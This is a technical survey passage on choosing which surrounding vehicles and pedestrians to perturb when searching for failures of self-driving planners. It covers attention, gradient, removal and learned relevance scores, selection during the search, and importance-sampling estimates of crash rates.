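In some networks, attention scores do not give a usable ranking of agents. According to *Not All Agents Matter* (2026), the planner SparseDrive spreads its attention over many agents and hardly changes it between possible manoeuvres. The planner in *VLG-Drive* (2026) puts 99.94% of its attention on a grid of image features, so a developer would first have to match grid cells to vehicles.

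### Gradient scores

A gradient score measures how much the network's output would change if an agent's input changed very slightly:

gᵢ = ‖∂y/∂xᵢ‖

Here y is the output, such as the planned speed, and xᵢ contains agent i's position and speed. One backward pass through the network is enough to calculate it for all the agents. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that people should find out which inputs matter by using methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients, instead of attention. Jain and Wallace's results support this to some extent, since gradient and removal scores generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either.

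Gradients could also detect car A when time-to-collision does not. A network that has learned to follow other cars sensibly should plan to slow down if A becomes slightly slower, even if the gap is not closing yet. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. If the network responds to A only when the gap is below 15 metres, A's gradient is zero at 20 metres, however hard A might brake a moment later. Car C could also score zero while the system is not planning to change lane.

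*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested gradient scores in networks that plan delivery routes. Perturbing the single highest-scoring location changed the network's decision in roughly half of all steps. Three gradient methods did almost equally well on this test but emphasised different kinds of information, so a method's success on it does not prove that the rest of its ranking is right. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez left gradients out of their comparison because the backward pass is too slow to use while driving. This would matter much less in a failure search, where each simulation run takes far longer than the backward pass.

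### Using attention in a failure search

Attention is best treated as a quick first ranking of what the network reads, which the developer then checks by removing or altering agents. The weights for all twenty agents in the motorway scene come from a single pass through the network, whereas testing the agents one at a time takes about twenty more. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs this kind of check on a finished planner without retraining it. The developer should also check a sample of agents from the bottom of the list, because checking only the highest-ranked agents would reveal harmless ones ranked too high but not dangerous ones ranked too low.

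The agents that receive little attention can be the most important ones to test. A driving network with the same blind spot as the car in the early pedestrian-crossing tests might assign almost no attention to someone waiting at the kerb, and a search guided by attention would then not perturb that pedestrian. Distance and reachability do not depend on the network's attention, so combining them with attention scores would help to keep such agents in the search.

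Reading attention or computing gradients also requires access to the network's internals, which a developer testing a supplier's compiled software does not have. The developer could use the weights from a different driving network, but these may be a poor guide to the system under test. Benabdelouahad and colleagues found that changing only the reward shifted attention substantially, and in Jost and colleagues' study, even copies of one network differed in which agents they found useful.

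## Relevance measured by intervention or learned from data

The most direct way to find out whether an agent affects the system under test is to change that agent and run the system again. Researchers call this counterfactual analysis because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Unlike attention, it also works on a supplier's compiled software. It takes many runs, so several research groups have trained faster models to predict the results.

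### Removing or disturbing one agent

A removal test deletes agent i from the scene and measures how much the result changes:

rᵢ = d(result with every agent, result without agent i)

The result can be the system's plan or the outcome of a whole run. For plans, d might be the average distance in metres between the two planned paths. For outcomes, it might be the change in miss distance, or 1 if a crash appears or disappears and 0 otherwise.

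A disturbance test leaves the agent in the scene, tries each permitted disturbance x, and keeps the largest change:

qᵢ = max over x of d(result when agent i behaves nominally, result when agent i does x)

The two tests can disagree about the same car. In *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026) describe a car that stops at a junction to let the tested car through. The tested car plans the same path with or without it, so they class the waiting car as irrelevant. They note that the human labels used by Gupta and colleagues mark such a car as important, and they consider this a weakness of human labelling. For a failure search, the human label is more useful, because if the search makes the waiting car pull out, the tested car may hit it.

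For n agents, a removal test takes n + 1 runs, and testing every pair takes another n(n − 1)/2. Disturbance tests take more runs because each agent has several disturbances to try. The table assumes twenty agents and the six disturbances per car used in Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer's simulation, each applied at one fixed moment. The planning time is 160 milliseconds, which Lusvarghi and colleagues report for Autoware, an open-source driving system. The simulation time is 47 seconds per run, taken from the lorry tests by Warner and colleagues.

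| Test | Runs | Time if each run is one plan | Time if each run is a full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each agent | 21 | 3.4 seconds | 16 minutes |
| Remove each agent and each pair | 211 | 34 seconds | 2.7 hours |
| Disturb each agent | 121 | 19 seconds | 1.6 hours |
| Disturb each agent and each pair | 6,961 | 19 minutes | 90 hours |

Warner and colleagues trained their whole adaptive stress test in about nine hours, so disturbing every pair in full simulation would take ten times as long as the search it was meant to shorten. If the other agents behave randomly, each test also needs repeating.

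Pair tests do provide information that single-agent tests cannot. With v defined as before (1 if disturbing a set of agents can cause a failure, 0 if not), the interaction between two agents is

v(i and j together) − v(i alone) − v(j alone)

For cars A and C, which cause a crash only together, this is 1. If either car could cause the crash alone, it would be −1. Shapley values give each car ½ in both cases.

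### Agents that hide each other's influence

A removal test gives both agents a score of zero when either alone would have had the same effect, as with the two pedestrians who block a car's path. Lusvarghi and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a car waits to turn left at a T-junction while two vehicles approach. To solve this, they start from an empty road and add one vehicle at a time. Each vehicle alone makes the car wait, so both count as relevant.

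Starting from an empty road causes the opposite error with A and C. When A brakes hard, removing C from the full scene changes the plan, because the system can then swerve into the middle lane. But adding C to an empty road changes nothing, because the system has no reason to leave its lane. A developer could run both tests, which takes 42 plans for twenty agents, but would still miss some agents. If any two of three cars are enough to box the system in, removing one from the full scene leaves it boxed in and adding one to an empty road leaves it free, so all three score zero on both tests.

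### Training a model to predict the change

A learned relevance model replaces these repeated runs with a quick estimate. The developer runs the tests offline on many scenes, records each agent's score as a label, and trains a model to predict the label from the scene.

Lusvarghi and colleagues did this for a simulated car running Autoware at one T-junction without traffic lights. They generated 10,000 scenes containing only vehicles. Each label is the average distance, over the next five seconds, between the path that Autoware plans on an empty road and the path it plans with one vehicle added. A vehicle that forced the car to slow down from 50 km/h, for example, had a label of 6.1 metres. The inputs are:

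- the tested car's position, heading, speed and destination;
- the other vehicle's size, type, position, heading and speed;
- the path that the other vehicle will follow over the next ten seconds, which the researchers obtained by running the traffic simulator ahead.

The model is a set of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. On the 20% of the data held back for testing, its typical error was 0.5 metres, and it explained 79% of the variation in the labels. It takes 0.9 milliseconds per vehicle, compared with 160 milliseconds to compute a new plan.

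Those two accuracy figures imply that the labels had a standard deviation of about 1.1 metres, although the largest label was 10.4 metres. Most vehicles must therefore have had little effect on the plan, and a model can have a low average error on such data even if its predictions are wrong for the few vehicles that matter. The training and test scenes also came from the same junction, so the result is no evidence that the model would work on other roads.

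The researchers also used the model to map where relevant vehicles could be. For each two-metre square, the program tried many speeds, headings and future paths and kept the highest score. This resembles a disturbance test, and a failure search could adapt it by giving the model the path that each permitted disturbance would produce. Scoring twenty agents with six disturbances each would take about a tenth of a second. But the model learned from ordinary simulated traffic, so its estimates for violent braking or swerving may be poor unless the training data includes such manoeuvres. In the published map for a car driving straight across the junction, everything behind the car scored zero. A search that relied on this map would leave out D, the car 15 metres behind the system on the motorway.

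Refaat, Ding and colleagues (2019) described an earlier model in *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation*. They wanted a self-driving car to spend its limited computing time on the agents most likely to affect its decisions. They got labels without a separate run for each agent by running their planner on recorded drives and logging which agents it reacted to. Their model combines features that a neural network extracts from the scene with features that engineers designed.

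A ranking needs only the right order, so a model of this kind can learn from pairs of agents. If agent i matters more than agent j and the model gives them scores fᵢ and fⱼ, a common loss for such pairs is

log(1 + exp(fⱼ − fᵢ))

This is 0.13 if the model scores i higher than j by 2, and 2.13 if it scores j higher by 2. The labels record the planner's reactions, so a model trained on them learns to imitate the planner, which is different from finding agents that could make the planner fail.

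### Scores from models of human driving

A developer can also apply removal tests to a stand-in for the system under test. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, wanted to judge a car's object detector by how much its mistakes would change the car's driving. They trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths from nuScenes. From a map and the last two seconds of object positions, it predicts where a car will go over roughly the next four seconds, as a probability for each 30-centimetre square of ground. Their score is

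PKL = Σ over future moments of KL(P ‖ Q)

where P is the prediction from the true objects and Q is the prediction from the detected ones. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log[P(x) ÷ Q(x)]

Suppose the network predicts a 90% chance of slowing down with car A in its input and a 20% chance without it. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.8), or about 1.15. If removing a distant car leaves the prediction unchanged, the divergence is zero.

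Philion and colleagues removed each object in turn and recalculated PKL to see which objects mattered. The most important objects were not always the closest. The researchers also asked people which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous, using cases where PKL and the standard nuScenes score disagreed. Of 730 answers about 75 scenes, 79% agreed with PKL. This supports using PKL to compare detectors, but the survey did not test its ranking of individual agents, and some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task. PKL also assumes that agents do not react to one another during the prediction, so it would miss a line of cars braking one after another.

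Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, measured influence without removing anyone. Their network predicts where driver B will go, either with or without being told where driver A will go. If knowing A's future changes the prediction for B, the two are probably interacting. The score averages this change over A's possible futures:

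I(A, B) = Σ over a of p(a) × KL(prediction for B given a ‖ prediction for B without it)

Here a is one possible future path for A, and p(a) is its probability. The average is the mutual information between the two drivers' futures. The network learned from 19 million recorded scenes, with a loss that penalised it for giving a low probability to what the drivers did. During training it received one driver's true future in 95% of examples and no future in the rest, so a single network could make predictions with or without that information. Giving it the other driver's future reduced its average error by 10%, from 3.49 to 3.14 metres.

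Tolstaya and colleagues then used the score to prune vehicles, keeping the N highest-scoring ones and measuring how much worse the network became at predicting the self-driving car's path. This worked better than keeping the nearest N vehicles up to N = 4, but worse for larger N, and they suggest combining score and distance. When they kept all vehicles visible but predicted futures only for the highest-scoring ones, accuracy improved as long as the network predicted at least the top three.

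The score has two weaknesses as a guide for failure search. First, it can be high for agents that don't affect each other, such as two cars that slow down side by side for a red light. Second, it gives little weight to rare behaviour. If A brakes hard once in a thousand opportunities and this changes the prediction for the system by 5, it adds only 0.005 to the score, and in practice probably nothing, because the program uses only A's six most likely futures. A search could instead calculate the change for one chosen disturbance, but the researchers caution that the network may predict poorly when given an unlikely future.

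### Selectors trained by their results

A selector can learn from the results of its choices instead of predicting a removal score. *RDAR* (Bosio, Woelki and colleagues, 2025) gives three objections to removal tests: they take n + 1 passes through the planner for n agents, a changed plan is not necessarily a worse one, and they miss delayed effects, such as a collision caused by overlooking a car several seconds earlier. *RDAR* instead trains a selector by reinforcement learning, using an already trained driving policy whose parameters stay fixed. At each step, the selector chooses k agents, the policy drives as if the others did not exist, and the selector receives the policy's driving reward.

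They tested the selector on 12,000 ten-second scenes from real urban driving. With ten agents visible, the share of scenes with a collision was:

| Agents visible to the driving policy | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|
| All | 0.68% |
| Ten chosen by a removal test | 0.75% |
| Ten chosen by the trained selector | 0.77% |
| Ten nearest | 1.34% |
| Ten at random | 12.5% |

The selector clearly outperformed selection by distance but not the removal test, so its advantage over that test in this experiment was speed. The agents hidden from the policy stayed on the road and behaved as usual, so the low collision rate shows only that the policy can handle ordinary traffic while observing ten agents. One of the hidden agents might still cause a crash if a search perturbed it.

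Qiu, Ouano and colleagues (2025), in *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning*, worked on planners that treat traffic as a game. Such a planner looks for a set of paths from which no participant would gain by deviating alone. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of players, so a game with three players instead of ten takes about 3% of the time. Their network reads everyone's recent movements and gives each other agent j a weight mⱼ between 0 and 1. During training, this weight multiplies the cost of coming close to that agent. The loss for planning is

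average of mⱼ(1 − mⱼ) + σ₃ × average of mⱼ + σ₄ × cost of the resulting path

The first term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, the second favours small games, and the third penalises leaving out an agent that the planner needed to avoid. The constants σ₃ and σ₄ set the balance between these terms. Once trained, the network drops every agent with a weight below 0.5.

The network typically made games 50–75% smaller. In simulations with ten agents, it kept an average of 2.75 players, including the planning agent. The planning agent's smallest distance from any other agent averaged 0.50 metres, compared with 0.57 for the full game and 0.48 when players were chosen by a distance threshold. The standard errors were as large as 0.04 metres, so the network's advantage over the distance threshold could be due to chance.

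*LLM-attacker*, by Mei, Nie and colleagues (2025), was designed for failure search. A language model writes a short program that scores the vehicles in a scene. The highest-scoring vehicles become attackers, and a simulator measures how often they make the tested car crash. Over several rounds, the language model reads the program and its success rate, suggests changes and rewrites it. Tuning the program took 4.4 hours on average, about half of it in simulation.

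The researchers compared the best program with random choice, lowest time-to-collision, and a "kinetic field" score that rates the risk from each vehicle's motion. They used recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The tested car either replayed its recorded path or followed a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of scenes with a collision.

| How the attackers were chosen | Replayed car, one attacker | Trained policy, one attacker | Trained policy, two attackers | Trained policy, five attackers |
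|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 22% | 27% | 37% |
| Lowest time-to-collision | 54% | 38% | 45% | 54% |
| Kinetic field | 58% | 38% | 45% | 55% |
| Program written by the language model | 64% | 45% | 51% | 55% |

The written program performed best with one or two attackers, but its lead disappeared with five. In one left turn across traffic, it selected the oncoming car and caused a crash, while the other two scores selected vehicles to the right and caused none. If the researchers tuned and compared the program on the same scenes, some of its lead may come from fitting them.

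Adding attackers in this experiment mostly gave more chances for one of them to hit the car. The method calculates each attacker's probability of collision separately and uses it to pick that attacker's path. It would therefore find the joint failure of A and C only by luck, because C's drift contributes only by blocking the car's escape.

*Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also concerns failure search, but the agents belong to the system under test, such as a large team trained to work together. Finding the members whose misbehaviour would do most harm involves both choosing the members and training them to behave as harmfully as possible. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten agents from a hundred, and the choice is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. The researchers used a mathematical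 transformation to separate the two tasks, then chose the members with a greedy algorithm and reinforcement learning. They also trained a value function that predicts how vulnerable each agent is.

A greedy algorithm adds whichever agent helps most at each step, which takes 955 evaluations instead of one for each of the trillions of groups. But it can miss pairs like A and C, because adding either one alone appears to achieve nothing.

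Only the last two of these methods were built to find failures, and the others need different labels before a search can rely on them.

| Method | Purpose | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Refaat and colleagues | Planning | The planner's logged reactions |
| Lusvarghi and colleagues | Perception and planning | Change in the plan when one vehicle is added |
| Philion and colleagues | Evaluating perception | Change in a predicted path when an object is missing |
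| Tolstaya and colleagues | Prediction and planning | Dependence between two drivers' futures |
| Bosio and colleagues | Planning | Driving reward when the policy sees only some agents |
| Qiu and colleagues | Prediction and planning | Quality of the prediction or plan from a smaller game |
| Mei and colleagues | Failure search and training | Collisions in simulation |
| *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | Failure search | Harm to the whole team |

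### What the labels leave out

Ordinary driving provides few examples of failure. The policy in Bosio and colleagues' study crashed in about one scene in 147 when it could see every agent. A model trained to predict crashes from such data could be right more than 99% of the time by labeling every scene safe. Graded labels, such as the change in miss distance, help because the model can also learn from near misses.

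Choosing scenes with more interaction also helps. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced the Waymo dataset, measured how much knowing one driver's future changed the prediction for another. The change exceeded 10 for 73% of pairs in scenes selected for interaction and for 48% in the standard set. But drivers who influence each other in recorded traffic nearly always avoid a crash, so the data contains few examples of drivers failing to give way. To learn what happens when an agent misbehaves, the model needs labels from simulations that perturb that agent.

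Labels based on the system's own plan also miss agents that the system wrongly ignores. The car in the early pedestrian-crossing tests would have planned the same path with or without a pedestrian at the kerb, so a model trained on its plans would learn to treat such pedestrians as irrelevant. Labels based on whether disturbing the pedestrian leads to a crash avoid this error, but they require full simulations.

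*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) mentions the related option of comparing rewards instead of paths, but notes that this requires knowing what each agent is trying to do. That is less of an obstacle in failure search, where the developer has already defined failure for the system under test. A separate planner, such as the one Philion and colleagues trained, can also supply labels. It may respond to agents that the system overlooks, but it has blind spots of its own. Human labels are another independent source, but they are expensive.

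Training a selector on failures found by an earlier search creates a feedback loop. Suppose the first search disturbs only cars ahead of the system. Every failure it records then involves a car ahead, and a selector trained on those records will give D a low score. The next search therefore doesn't disturb D, finds no failure involving it, and appears to confirm the score. An agent that the search never disturbed should count as unlabelled rather than harmless.

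The adversarial training in the study by Mei and colleagues has a similar problem. They trained one driving policy on recorded scenes plus scenes with two selected attackers, and another on recorded scenes alone. In test scenes with two attackers, the adversarially trained policy crashed in 24% and the other in 45%. But the same program selected the attackers for both training and testing, so the comparison does not show whether adversarial training made the policy safer against vehicles the program would not select. The results in ordinary scenes, which had no selected attackers, are better evidence of a general improvement. There, the crash rates were 9% with adversarial training and 23% without it.

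The usual remedy for the loop is to keep trying agents with low scores. During training, Bosio and colleagues draw agents at random, with better odds for higher scores, and reward the selector for keeping its scores fairly even. Runs spent on random agents can still produce crashes. In the experiment by Mei and colleagues, one random attacker made the trained policy crash about half as often as the attacker chosen by the best program. Pairs are harder to cover. If a search of 1,000 runs spends 100 of them on random pairs from twenty agents, the chance of trying A and C together at least once is 41%, and the search must still find the right disturbances for them. Unpruned control runs can also provide labels for agents that the selector would never choose.

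Another remedy is to gather failures with several different selectors. When Mei and colleagues compared methods with larger numbers of attackers, some had identical success rates against the trained policy but produced collisions in different scenes. Labels from any one method would have missed some of these failures.

### When the system under test changes

Scores based on a particular planner may become outdated when its developers change it. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which evaluates perception by a planner's reactions, advises comparing scores only if they come from the same planner. Jost and colleagues found that even retraining can change which agents a network responds to. In their attention study, Benabdelouahad and colleagues compared a network penalised for low time-to-collision with one that was not. In 16 of 26 scenes, the penalised network gave other agents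 more attention during safe driving, by an average of 151%.

The best evidence that a selector can carry over to another policy is indirect and comes from Mei and colleagues. Their program reached success rates of at least 83% during tuning. In the final comparison, only the replayed car crashed that often, so they presumably tuned the program against replay. Against the trained policy, it still led the next-best method by 7 percentage points with one attacker and 5 with two. This suggests that some features of a good attacker, such as being in a position to cross the car's path, matter for many policies. But a replayed car cannot react, so the experiment is weak evidence that a selector would carry over from one capable driving system to another.

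Qiu and colleagues tested transfer to new kinds of scenes without changing the planner. They used their ten-agent network on recordings of real pedestrians and in scenes with twenty agents, where they first narrowed the choice to the nearest ten. The network predicted paths about as accurately as the other selection methods, but those methods all had similar errors, so the tests could hardly have revealed a poor selector.

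A score that does not depend on any planner avoids the problem, and Tolstaya and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method. But such a score cannot reflect a weakness peculiar to one system, such as ignoring pedestrians at the kerb. A developer who prefers planner-specific scores can check them after each update by repeating the direct tests on a sample of scenes. At Autoware's planning speed, removing each of twenty agents in turn from 100 scenes would take less than six minutes. Checking for new crashes would take longer, because it requires disturbing the agents in full simulations.

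## How agents are selected during a search, and how much is saved

Whichever score a developer uses, the search also needs a rule for when to apply it. Some methods choose agents once, before a run begins, while others choose again at every step. Published savings range from about tenfold to more than a hundred-thousandfold, and much of that variation arises because the studies counted different things.

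### Counting the joint choices

Suppose that each surrounding agent has five choices at every step: carry on as normal, or undergo one of four disturbances. Twenty agents then have 5²⁰ joint choices per step, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. Two chosen agents have 25. A developer who doesn't know which two to choose could try all 190 pairs, which makes 4,750 choices. (Only 3,121 of these are different, because the pairs overlap whenever just one agent, or none, does anything unusual.)

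Going from twenty agents to two therefore divides the number of combinations by 3.8 trillion, but no real search saves that much, because no sensible search tries every combination. A purely random search may need no more runs with twenty agents than with two. If a crash requires one particular choice from A and one from C, and the other eighteen agents make no difference, random choices produce the crash one time in 25 whether or not the search disturbs those eighteen. But disturbing them means that, on average, fourteen of them do something unnecessary at each step, which makes the crash look far less likely than it is.

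A guided search also has to identify which agent's behaviour mattered. This gets harder with more agents, but the difficulty grows much more slowly than the number of agents. When Koren and colleagues added a second pedestrian to their crossing, the neural network needed only a quarter more simulation steps, though tree search needed about three times as many. Pruning can still be worthwhile in crowded scenes. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) reports that methods for finding failures often scale poorly when many agents can each follow many paths.

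The time spent scoring agents reduces the saving further. Suppose pruning cuts a search from 1,000 runs to 250, and each run takes 47 seconds, as in the lorry tests. The search time falls from 13.1 hours to 3.3, a fourfold saving. If the developer first disturbs each of the twenty agents in full simulation to score them, which takes 1.6 hours, the saving is only 2.7-fold.

### Selecting once or at every step

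A search that selects agents once needs to score them only once, and it can build up a long manoeuvre by the same car. Li and colleagues work this way. *SaFeR* (2026), a generator of dangerous driving scenes, steers a single "critical background vehicle". However, an agent's importance can change during the run. In the motorway scene, a search that selected once by time-to-collision would never return to A.

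Reselection can follow the danger as it moves from A to C, even if the search disturbs only one agent at a time. The table compares the number of possible sequences over ten steps.

| Rule | Joint choices per step | Sequences over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Disturb all twenty agents | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹³⁹ |
| Disturb any one agent, which the search chooses | 81 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Disturb the same two agents throughout | 25 | 9.5 × 10¹³ |
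| Disturb one agent, which a score picks at each step | 5 | 9.8 × 10⁶ |

The last rule has the fewest sequences but depends most on the score. It can interrupt a manoeuvre that needs several seconds, because the selected agent may change halfway through. It also repeats the scoring in every round. With a removal test that takes 3.4 seconds for twenty agents, ten rounds would add 34 seconds to a 47-second run, whereas attention weights would add almost no time.

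Perturbing only one agent at a time may miss some failures. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that coordinated disturbances of several agents exposed weaknesses that simpler single-agent methods had not found.

### Solving the scene one pair at a time

Corso and colleagues keep every agent available to the search but analyse each one separately. They want to know v(s), the probability that the system eventually fails from state s. (This is a probability, unlike the yes-or-no v(S) for sets of agents.) A search that knew v exactly could choose each disturbance x with probability

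p(x | s) × v(s′) ÷ v(s)

where s′ is the state that the disturbance leads to. Every run would then end in a failure, and likely failures would turn up more often than unlikely ones. Suppose an undisturbed step has probability 0.976 and leads to a state with a 0.1% chance of failure, while hard braking has probability 0.001 and leads to a state with a 50% chance. The products are 0.00098 and 0.0005. If these were the only options, the search would choose hard braking about a third of the time.

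The table is hard to compute because it grows quickly with the number of vehicles. In Corso and colleagues' simulation, each vehicle has 900 possible states, so a pair has 810,000 and five vehicles have about 6 × 10¹⁴. They therefore solve a separate problem for the tested car and each of the four others, working backwards from the collision. A neural network then combines the four answers in a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the state. The network also learns a fifth estimate from runs of the full scene, which is included in the sum to cover failures that no pair predicts. The joint crash of A and C would depend on this fifth estimate, because neither car can cause it when alone with the tested car.

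They tested the method on a left turn at a T-junction, allowing only one car to be disturbed at each step. In 1,000 runs per method, the share that ended in a collision was:

| Method | Two cars in the scene | Five cars in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Cross-entropy method, which shifts the probabilities towards past failures | 0.9% | 0.27% |
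| Pairwise solutions (for two cars, the single pair) | 16.7% | 22.2% |

With five cars, the pairwise method found about 200 times as many failures as random traffic and seven times as many as equal probabilities. Its failures were also much more plausible than those from equal probabilities. But the comparison counts only the final runs, not the computing needed to solve the pairs and train the network. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that letting one car act at a time limits how complex the failures can be.

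### Disturbing one vehicle at critical moments

Feng and colleagues had a different aim in 2021: to estimate how often a self-driving car crashes, using far fewer tests than random traffic would need. They called their simulation a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment. Once per simulated second, it goes through the following steps:

1. The program scores each nearby vehicle by adding up the criticalities of its 33 possible manoeuvres (31 accelerations and a lane change to either side). Criticality is again natural probability times the chance of a crash, which the program estimates with simple driver models in place of the tested car.
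2. If any vehicle scores above a threshold, which can be zero, the moment counts as critical and the program selects the vehicle with the highest score.
3. With probability ε, the selected vehicle draws its manoeuvre from natural driving. Otherwise it draws one in proportion to criticality.
4. All the other vehicles draw their manoeuvres from natural driving.

In the earlier example, the swerve has a criticality of 0.0000009 and braking has a criticality of 0.00001. If these are the vehicle's only dangerous manoeuvres and ε is 0.5, it brakes about 46% of the time and swerves about 4% of the time. In natural driving it would brake once in a hundred opportunities and swerve once in a million.

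The researchers tested two simulated cars over 400 metres of motorway per test, one following standard driver models and one trained by reinforcement learning. They counted the tests needed to bring the 90% confidence margin of error down to 30% of the estimated crash rate. With random traffic, reaching this precision takes about 30 crashes, since (1.645 ÷ 0.3)² ≈ 30, so a safer car needs more random tests.

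| Tested car | Tests in random traffic | Tests with selected disturbances | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard driver models | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 times |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |

Ten repeats of the experiment with ε at 0.5 took an average of 114,000 tests for the first car and 6,010 for the second, which changes the reduction factors to about 390 and 23,000. Whether chance or different settings caused the gap, a single acceleration factor for a method should be read as a rough order of magnitude.

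Scoring at every step added little time, with each test taking only about 10% longer than in random traffic. On 500 processor cores, the time for the first car fell from 19 hours to 197 seconds. Preparing the crash estimates for car-following took another 20 minutes on a desktop computer, but the program can reuse them for other cars.

### Turning crashes into a crash rate

In the simulation for the second car, 4.6% of tests ended in an accident, which says nothing directly about its accident rate in ordinary traffic. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each crash a weight. Let x be everything the surrounding agents do during a run, p(x) its probability in natural traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Let c(x) be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if not. Then

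P(crash) = Σ p(x) c(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × c(x)

The second sum is an average over test runs, so n runs give the estimate

(1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ) c(xᵢ), with W(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x)

The probability of a run is a product over agents and steps. An unselected agent that draws from natural driving contributes the same factor to p and q, so its factor cancels. The weight becomes

W(x) = product over critical moments of p(uₜ | sₜ) ÷ q(uₜ | sₜ)

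where uₜ is the selected agent's manoeuvre. In the example above, the braking has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.02, so each crash it causes counts as a fiftieth of a crash.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if q(x) is above zero for every crash that natural traffic could produce. This condition still holds when the search selects the wrong agent, but the estimate becomes less precise, and the developer can make up for that with more runs.

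Even though the weights correct for any number of disturbed agents, disturbing few is strongly preferable because each disturbed decision multiplies the weight by another uncertain factor. Suppose each factor has an average of 1 and an average square of 1.1. With three disturbed decisions, the average squared weight is 1.3. With twenty agents disturbed for ten steps, there are 200 factors and the average squared weight is 190 million. A few runs with enormous weights would then dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues prove a general version of this result, and show that leaving out decisions that strongly affect the outcome also adds variance.

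### Why fixing the other agents causes bias

Suppose that in natural traffic A brakes hard in one run in 1,000, and C independently drifts at the wrong moment in one run in 10,000. The crash they cause together then happens in one run in 10 million. The search makes A brake hard in half of all runs, and the developer has three options for C.

| Treatment of C | Share of runs that crash | Weight of each crash | Long-run estimate |
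|---|---|---|---|
| Natural variation | 1 in 20,000 | 0.002 | 1 in 10 million |
| Fixed at its nominal behaviour | None | – | 0 |
| Disturbed too, so that it drifts in half of the runs | 1 in 4 | 0.0000004 | 1 in 10 million |

With C fixed, q(x) is zero for every run in which C drifts, so more runs can't correct the estimate. An estimate of zero might make a developer suspicious, but the error is harder to notice if the system also has another kind of crash that doesn't need C to drift. If that crash happens twice in 10 million runs, the estimate settles at about 2 in 10 million when the true rate is 3 in 10 million, and the margin of error keeps shrinking as runs are added.

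The estimated crash rate also depends on whether the weight includes the probability that C would have behaved nominally. If it does, the program estimates how often crashes happen while C behaves nominally, which can never exceed the true rate. If it doesn't, the program estimates the crash rate in traffic where C always behaves nominally. That rate can be too high when the fixed behaviour is itself dangerous, as with replayed cars that never give way.

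Natural variation removes the bias, but a short test can still give a poor estimate. In 1,000 runs with C varying naturally, there is a 95% chance of no joint crash, so most short tests would give an estimated crash probability of zero. A few would give an estimate that is far too high, and only the average over many such tests is right.

The estimate is also only as realistic as the traffic model behind p(x). *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the method, which still selects one vehicle at each step. In its model of natural traffic, drivers can make human mistakes by overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjust how often this happens until the mix of crashes resembles real records.

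Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, report 2.93 crashes per million miles in this simulated traffic, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The rates match closely partly because of the adjustment, so the match is weak evidence that the model would predict anything else correctly. They then tested Autoware.Universe, a version of the open-source driving system, and estimated about 3,000 crashes per million miles, a thousand times the human rate. At that rate, random traffic would produce 30 crashes in roughly 10,000 miles, so importance sampling is much less valuable here than for a car that seldom crashes.

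### Mixing in natural traffic

A crash can have a very large weight if it comes from manoeuvres that the program rated as harmless and therefore rarely chose. Mixing in some natural driving limits how large the weight can get, but the limit depends on how the developer mixes it in.

One way is to draw a share e of whole runs from natural traffic and the rest from a disturbed distribution g. The probability of any run is then

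q(x) = e × p(x) + (1 − e) × g(x)

Since the second term cannot be negative, q(x) is at least e × p(x), and the weight p(x) ÷ q(x) is at most 1/e. If one run in ten is natural, no crash can have a weight above 10. The program must use the combined q(x) to weight every run, including the natural ones, so it has to calculate how likely the disturbed distribution was to produce each run.

This cap also limits how many extra runs a poor selection can require. The average of W² × c(x) is at most 1/e times the average of W × c(x), which is the crash rate. For rare crashes, the method therefore needs at most about 1/e times as many runs as random traffic for the same precision, or about ten times as many when e is 0.1.

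The other way, which Feng and colleagues used, is to mix at each critical moment. Each factor in the weight is then at most 1/ε, but the factors multiply, so with T critical moments the only general bound is

W(x) ≤ (1/ε)ᵀ

With ε at 0.5 and ten critical moments, the bound on the weight is 1,024. A crash with that weight would count as much as about 47,000 of the braking crashes in the earlier example. Weights approach the bound only when the vehicle keeps choosing manoeuvres that the program rated harmless and a crash follows anyway. This is most likely when the simple driver models match the tested car poorly.

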